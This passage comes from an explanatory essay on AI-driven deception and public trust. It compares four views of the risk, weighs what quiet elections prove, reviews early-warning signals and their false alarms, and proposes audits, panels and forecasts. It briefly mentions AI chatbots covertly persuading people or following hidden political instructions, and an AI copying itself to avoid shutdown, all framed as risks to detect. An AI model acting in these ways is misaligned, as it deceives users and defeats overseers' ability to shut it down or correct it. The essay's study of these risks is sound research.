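| The harms add up | Local newspapers, fact-checkers and stress tests of public information | Products that do too much damage together, even if each looks acceptable alone |
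| Future AI is the main danger | Trustworthy assistants; persuasion tests before release; audits for hidden loyalties | Training AI to manipulate people; control of most people's assistants by one company |

Some of these proposals conflict. An election office might want a large campaign warning voters about deepfakes, but the sceptics would point out that such warnings can make people doubt true reports too. Testing unreleased models for extreme persuasive ability could one day prevent lock-in, but it would not help people who lose their savings to voice-cloning scams.

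All four groups should be able to accept some measures. Enforcing fraud law helps present victims, whatever one believes about future risks. Provenance records would make it harder to dismiss at least some genuine recordings as fake. Direct lines between rival militaries are cheap and would be worth having even without AI. Companies could also publish the standing instructions they give their chatbots and let independent researchers study how the chatbots discuss politics. This would give the sceptics better data on exposure and give people who fear secret manipulation a better chance of catching it, although published instructions cannot reveal a bias that comes from training.

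### The case for dropping the division

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh call the split between near-term and long-term camps a mistake. Decisions about today's systems affect which systems companies build next and which institutions will be able to govern them. A regulator that learns to audit chatbots for political bias in 2026 will be better prepared for a far more persuasive model in 2031.

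Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) propose in *Bridging the gap* to use the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Their example is protecting public debate and informed decision-making in democracies. One person might support this to keep the next election fair, and another because humanity will need sound judgement to deal with advanced AI.

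In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher want people to separate judgements about a particular risk from the politics of risk, such as who gains attention or funding when one danger is in the news. They fear that the quarrel over short- and long-term risks could leave both unmanaged. Their advice would improve many of these arguments, since a company's stake in talking about extinction is not evidence about whether extinction is likely.

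These writers are right that "short-term" and "long-term" are poor categories for policy, as Prunkl and Whittlestone's separate dimensions already suggested. The shared measures show that people can cooperate without settling the argument. But people stop agreeing on what to do when the measures become expensive or intrusive, and then it matters how bad they think the worst case is.

How the harms are classed can affect which programmes a government funds. Suppose a programme to verify recordings during military crises costs $500 million a year and prevents $300 million of fraud. A government that counts only the fraud will reject it. But if the programme also reduces the yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill 20 million people by one in 100,000, it saves an average of 200 lives a year. At $5 million per life, that adds $1 billion, bringing the total benefit to $1.3 billion. Two ministers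 who agree about the fraud could still vote differently because they disagree about the risk of war, which neither can measure.

The worst case also affects how long a government can wait before acting. Spending five years gathering better evidence allows five years of avoidable damage if trust later recovers. But if the damage weakens society's ability to repair itself, a remedy adopted after five years might no longer work.

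Restrictions on speech are the hardest case, because a severe enough worst case could seem to justify almost anything. A ban on all AI-made political content would have stopped all 78 election deepfakes that Kapoor and Narayanan studied, but half of them weren't deceptive, including the cloned voice of a candidate with laryngitis. People who fear a collapse might accept that loss, which will seem absurd to those who think deepfakes change few votes. But people who fear lock-in have a strong reason to oppose such a ban, because a government that can remove falsehoods can also remove true reports that embarrass it. In May 2025 India blocked The Wire over a story about a lost fighter jet, and the Indian government later confirmed that the country had lost some jets.

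## What evidence would tell the views apart

Events in the next few years are unlikely to settle the disagreement about the worst case, because holders of all four views expect much the same things in that time: many fakes, small measured effects and no collapse. Those who think the harms are limited expect this to continue. Those who fear accumulation expect it because, as in the resilience model, a society can weaken for years before anything breaks. Those who fear lock-in are mostly worried about systems that nobody has built.

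The wider argument about AI has the same problem. In July 2025 the research centre CSET hosted a two-day workshop where people with opposed expectations, including Sayash Kapoor and a co-author of Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, looked for strong disagreements about the near future. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they were surprised to find none, although they disagreed wildly about the long term. Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Nicholas Carlini all signed the essay, which calls for measures that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives. It is about AI progress in general, but people who disagree about deception need such measures too.

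### Where the predictions differ

The table lists five observations on which the views differ. Few proponents have made these predictions explicitly, so most entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Observation | Harms are limited | Harms are serious now | Harms add up | Future AI is the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after an exposed hoax | Recovers at a steady speed | Recovers faster where authorities act quickly | Recovers more slowly after each hoax | No clear pattern yet |
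| Persuasive effect as training and time with a system increase | Levels off | Matters less than who misuses the system | May level off without removing the danger | Keeps growing |
| Covert effects over many months | Fade about as fast as they build | Small for most people, grave for a few | Add up across topics and institutions | Add up among people who rely on one assistant |
| A fake changes a state's decision in a crisis | Very rare, because officials check | Possible, and better checks can prevent it | More likely as trust falls | More likely as AI improves |
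| Rulers who control assistants | No harder to remove than rulers who control television | Harder to remove, as with other abuses of power | Harder to remove as courts and newspapers weaken | Much harder to remove, perhaps impossible |

The column for present harms is the vaguest because that view is mainly about priorities. A better test would compare how much harm a million dollars prevents when police spend it on fraud with how much it prevents when researchers spend it on future systems, but we can currently measure only the first.

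Evidence against one view does not necessarily support rival views. If AI systems stopped becoming more persuasive, lock-in would look less likely, but large numbers of ordinary fakes could still exhaust fact-checkers. One well-documented case of a fake changing a military decision would prove that this can happen but leave the odds of nuclear war almost as uncertain as before.

The prediction about rulers is the hardest to test. A ruler who can take over a country's chatbots was probably already secure in power, so a long reign afterwards would be weak evidence that controlling them helped. Researchers would need to compare similar regimes before and after some of them gained control of chatbots, and follow them for decades, by which time it might be too late to use the answer.

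### How much a quiet election proves

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one view than under another. In this example, an election is "quiet" if there is no sign that AI deception changed the result or led many people to reject it. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Observation | Probability if harms are limited | Probability if harms add up | What it favours |
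|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet election | 0.95 | 0.85 | Limited harms, by 1.1 to 1 |
| Ten quiet elections | 0.60 | 0.20 | Limited harms, by 3 to 1 |
| One disrupted election | 0.05 | 0.15 | Accumulation, by 3 to 1 |
| One well-measured slowdown in the recovery of trust | 0.2 | 0.6 | Accumulation, by 3 to 1 |

Someone who starts out thinking the limited-harms view is four times as likely as the accumulation view should raise that to about twelve times after ten quiet elections. A single well-measured slowdown would then bring it back to about four times. Each quiet election is weak evidence because both views make it likely.

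The calculation also assumes that the ten elections are independent. Ten elections held in the same month, with the same chatbots and platforms, would provide less evidence than ten spread over many years and countries.

Quiet elections provide almost no evidence about future systems. Someone who fears lock-in by the AI of 2035 might give a quiet election today a probability of 0.94, and a sceptic might give it 0.95. Ten quiet elections would then favour the sceptic's view by only 1.1 to 1.

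The most important invented number is 0.2, the probability of measuring a slowdown when there is no danger. If such false alarms are common, a slowdown is much weaker evidence than the table suggests. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied this problem for years.

### Early-warning signals

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and may not change back. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) compare such a system to a ball in a well. When the sides are steep, a nudged ball soon rolls back to the bottom. As the system approaches a tipping point, the sides become shallower and the ball takes longer to return. This slower recovery, called critical slowing down, is the usual warning sign.

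The same idea could apply to public trust. Suppose a scandal lowers trust by 10 points. If trust regains 40% of the remaining loss each month, it will be about 2 points down after three months. If it regains 10% a month, it will be about 7 points down.

Slower recovery also shows up in the data when there is no scandal, because small events are always moving trust up or down. With slow recovery, each month's figure stays closer to the previous month's. Autocorrelation, which measures this similarity, would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in this example. The swings also get larger, because new shocks arrive before old ones have faded. If a typical month's events move trust by 1 point, trust's typical distance from its normal level would grow from about 1.3 points to 2.3. An analyst could look for both changes before anything dramatic happened.

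The best evidence that this works in human societies comes from the Pueblo peoples of what is now the south-western United States. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used tree rings to count the trees people felled for building each year over eight centuries. In that time there were five transformations, in which people abandoned established settlements and styles and building fell sharply. Autocorrelation had risen for decades before four of them. Using 1,000 randomised versions of the records, the researchers estimated a 0.4% probability that chance would produce such a pattern.

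The exception was the last and most complete of the five collapses, which came without a clear warning. In the late 1200s, all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region during a severe downturn in the climate. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that this collapse was of a different kind from the others. They also had to use tree-felling as a rough measure of people's confidence in their way of life, and they knew in advance when each period had ended.

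There is some evidence from modern politics too. Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, report critical slowing down before a shift in American party support, which they date to 1991. The party that had lost support did not regain it when it became as attractive as before. People who fear accumulation expect this kind of irreversible change, but the researchers found it long after the event.

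### False alarms

Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that applied early-warning methods to real data. About 68% reported success and only 3% reported failure. Social science accounted for 12% of the papers, and none of those reported a failure. This record is suspicious because, as they point out, journals prefer positive results and most researchers looked for warnings where they already knew a tipping point had occurred.

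That second habit can mislead even a careful researcher. A system can collapse through bad luck, when several shocks push it the same way. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that such a run of shocks can raise autocorrelation even though the system was stable beforehand and nobody could have predicted the collapse. Someone who studies only collapses will count that rise as a successful warning. They will learn how often a warning came before a collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows a warning.

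Early warning indicators can be unreliable. *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) examined 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. When the swings in a population grew significantly larger, an abrupt change accompanied them only about one time in seven. When autocorrelation rose, the rate was about one in five. Both indicators also missed many abrupt changes.

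A steady trend can also set off a false alarm. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 22 systems that grew or shrank without any tipping point, and 11 of them still showed both warning signs. Removing the trend from the data eliminated the false signals. Trust in the American news media has been falling for decades, and an analyst who forgot to remove that decline could easily mistake it for an approaching collapse.

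Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three questions that people often treat as one: whether a system can show critical slowing down, whether anyone can detect it in the available data, and whether detecting it helps to predict a collapse. In their study of honeybee colonies, mathematical models of a colony showed slowing down, but detecting it in simulations took about 1,600 days of data.

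Proverbio and colleagues then analysed temperature records from ten real hives, five of which had collapsed after a mite infestation. The standard warning signs were about as good as guessing, or worse, at distinguishing the hives that collapsed from the healthy ones. A simple fall in average temperature did slightly better. If the same were true of societies, the more useful sign would be a fall in average trust, which wouldn't tell the views apart because both the sceptics and their opponents can explain it.

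Social data are probably harder to use than hive temperatures. The theory assumes that a system approaches its tipping point slowly while small random shocks disturb it, but societies also undergo large shocks such as wars, pandemics and changes of government. Measurements of trust are also sparse. Many surveys are annual, and even with monthly surveys, chance could easily make the autocorrelations of two five-year periods differ by 0.2, so researchers could not reliably detect a rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

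*Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) examined whether school climate strikes had brought German politics close to a tipping point, and concluded that such judgements can probably be made only in hindsight. The absence of a warning would not be reassuring either, because *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) found that some systems change abruptly without slowing down first. Kasirzadeh leaves open which signals would precede an AI-driven collapse.

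False alarms therefore weaken the evidence in the earlier example. If the probability of seeing a slowdown when harms are limited were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the slowdown would favour accumulation by only 1.2 to 1. The example also depends heavily on the condition "well-measured", and no existing survey of trust was designed to meet that standard.

### Following trust and chatbots over time

A better survey would measure directly how quickly trust recovers, instead of inferring it from small swings. Researchers could recruit several thousand people in each of several countries, ask them every month how much they trust courts, newspapers and election officials, and interview them again within days of a hoax being exposed. Their earlier answers would serve as a baseline. After several years, researchers could check whether trust was taking longer to recover than it used to.

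Such a panel could not show that AI had caused a slowdown, because a recession or a partisan attack on the courts might have the same effect. Some hoaxes are also much worse than others, so researchers would have to compare similar ones. People who agree to answer questions every month may trust institutions more than those who refuse, and the people who refuse could be the ones whose trust is not recovering.

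Audits could look for political drift in chatbots. Every week, auditors would use ordinary accounts to ask each major chatbot the same questions, in several languages and while posing as users with different political views. Reviewers would rate the slant of each answer without knowing which chatbot wrote it or when. The questions should include everyday ones about jobs or bills, since a company might slant those answers too. If a chatbot slanted one answer in a hundred, an audit of 100 questions would have a 37% chance of finding none of the slanted answers. With 500 questions, the chance would be less than 1%.

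An audit would not reveal whether answers had changed because of new training data, a change in the news or a deliberate instruction. Auditors would also struggle to reproduce the private history of someone who has used the same assistant for years. Finding a biased answer would not show that anyone believed it.

Researchers need longer field experiments to find out whether influence builds up over time. Weekly surveys during the covert-persuasion experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, but eight weeks may be too short to tell. If covert persuasion accumulated without fading, the effect of 0.034 SD at the end of their experiment would reach about 0.22 SD after a year. If it faded as quickly as the effect in their pilot on social media, which lost about 40% of its strength in three weeks, it would level off at just under 0.05 SD.

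A year-long experiment of the same size could easily distinguish these two outcomes. If people dropped out at the same rate as before, about a quarter would remain, which should still be enough. The bigger problem is that those who stayed might be the ones who trusted the chatbot most. Researchers would also have to tell people beforehand that they might see persuasive material, which could make them more wary. A year with a 2027 model could not show what ten years with a much better one would do, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment as models improved.

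### Crisis simulations and dated forecasts

A good crisis simulation would give every team of officials the same accurate intelligence and show a convincing fake video to a random half of the teams. The account of the NATO exercise lacks this comparison. If 10% of teams would order a strike without the video and 30% would with it, researchers would need about 60 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With five people in a team, that is 600 officials, far more than most governments would spare. Testing officials individually would require fewer people but would leave out the colleagues who might talk them out of a mistake.

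Even a large simulation could not show how often fakes reach real leaders, or how those leaders behave when lives are at stake. Governments could supply some of that evidence by recording each time a suspected fake reached an intelligence briefing and what happened next, then releasing the records after ten or twenty years. The delay would make the records more useful to historians than to today's ministers, though allied governments might share them with each other sooner.

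People could commit themselves in advance by making forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 exercise in which 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic at 0.12%. The participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

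The two groups also found different questions informative. The worried group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Both groups thought it would matter whether independent testers found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. That exercise covered every kind of AI catastrophe. Questions about deception could be narrower, for example:

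- Will an AI limited to human message length and typing speed beat elite debaters by at least 3 percentage points in an experiment published by the end of 2030?
- Will an official inquiry conclude by then that an AI-made fake led a government to use force or put its forces on alert?
- Will outside auditors find by then that a chatbot with more than 100 million users had followed a hidden political instruction for over a month?
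- Will trust take at least 50% longer to recover from similar hoaxes in 2030 than in 2027?

A "yes" to the first question would support those who expect persuasion to keep improving, and a "yes" to the last would support those who fear accumulation. A "yes" to either of the other two would be an important discovery, but a "no" might only mean that governments and companies had kept the evidence secret. Forecasting such questions well would also be limited evidence of good judgement about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's being right about 2030 should make us trust its forecasts for 2100. No question with a deadline in 2030 can settle whether a regime that controls its citizens' AI assistants would last for centuries.
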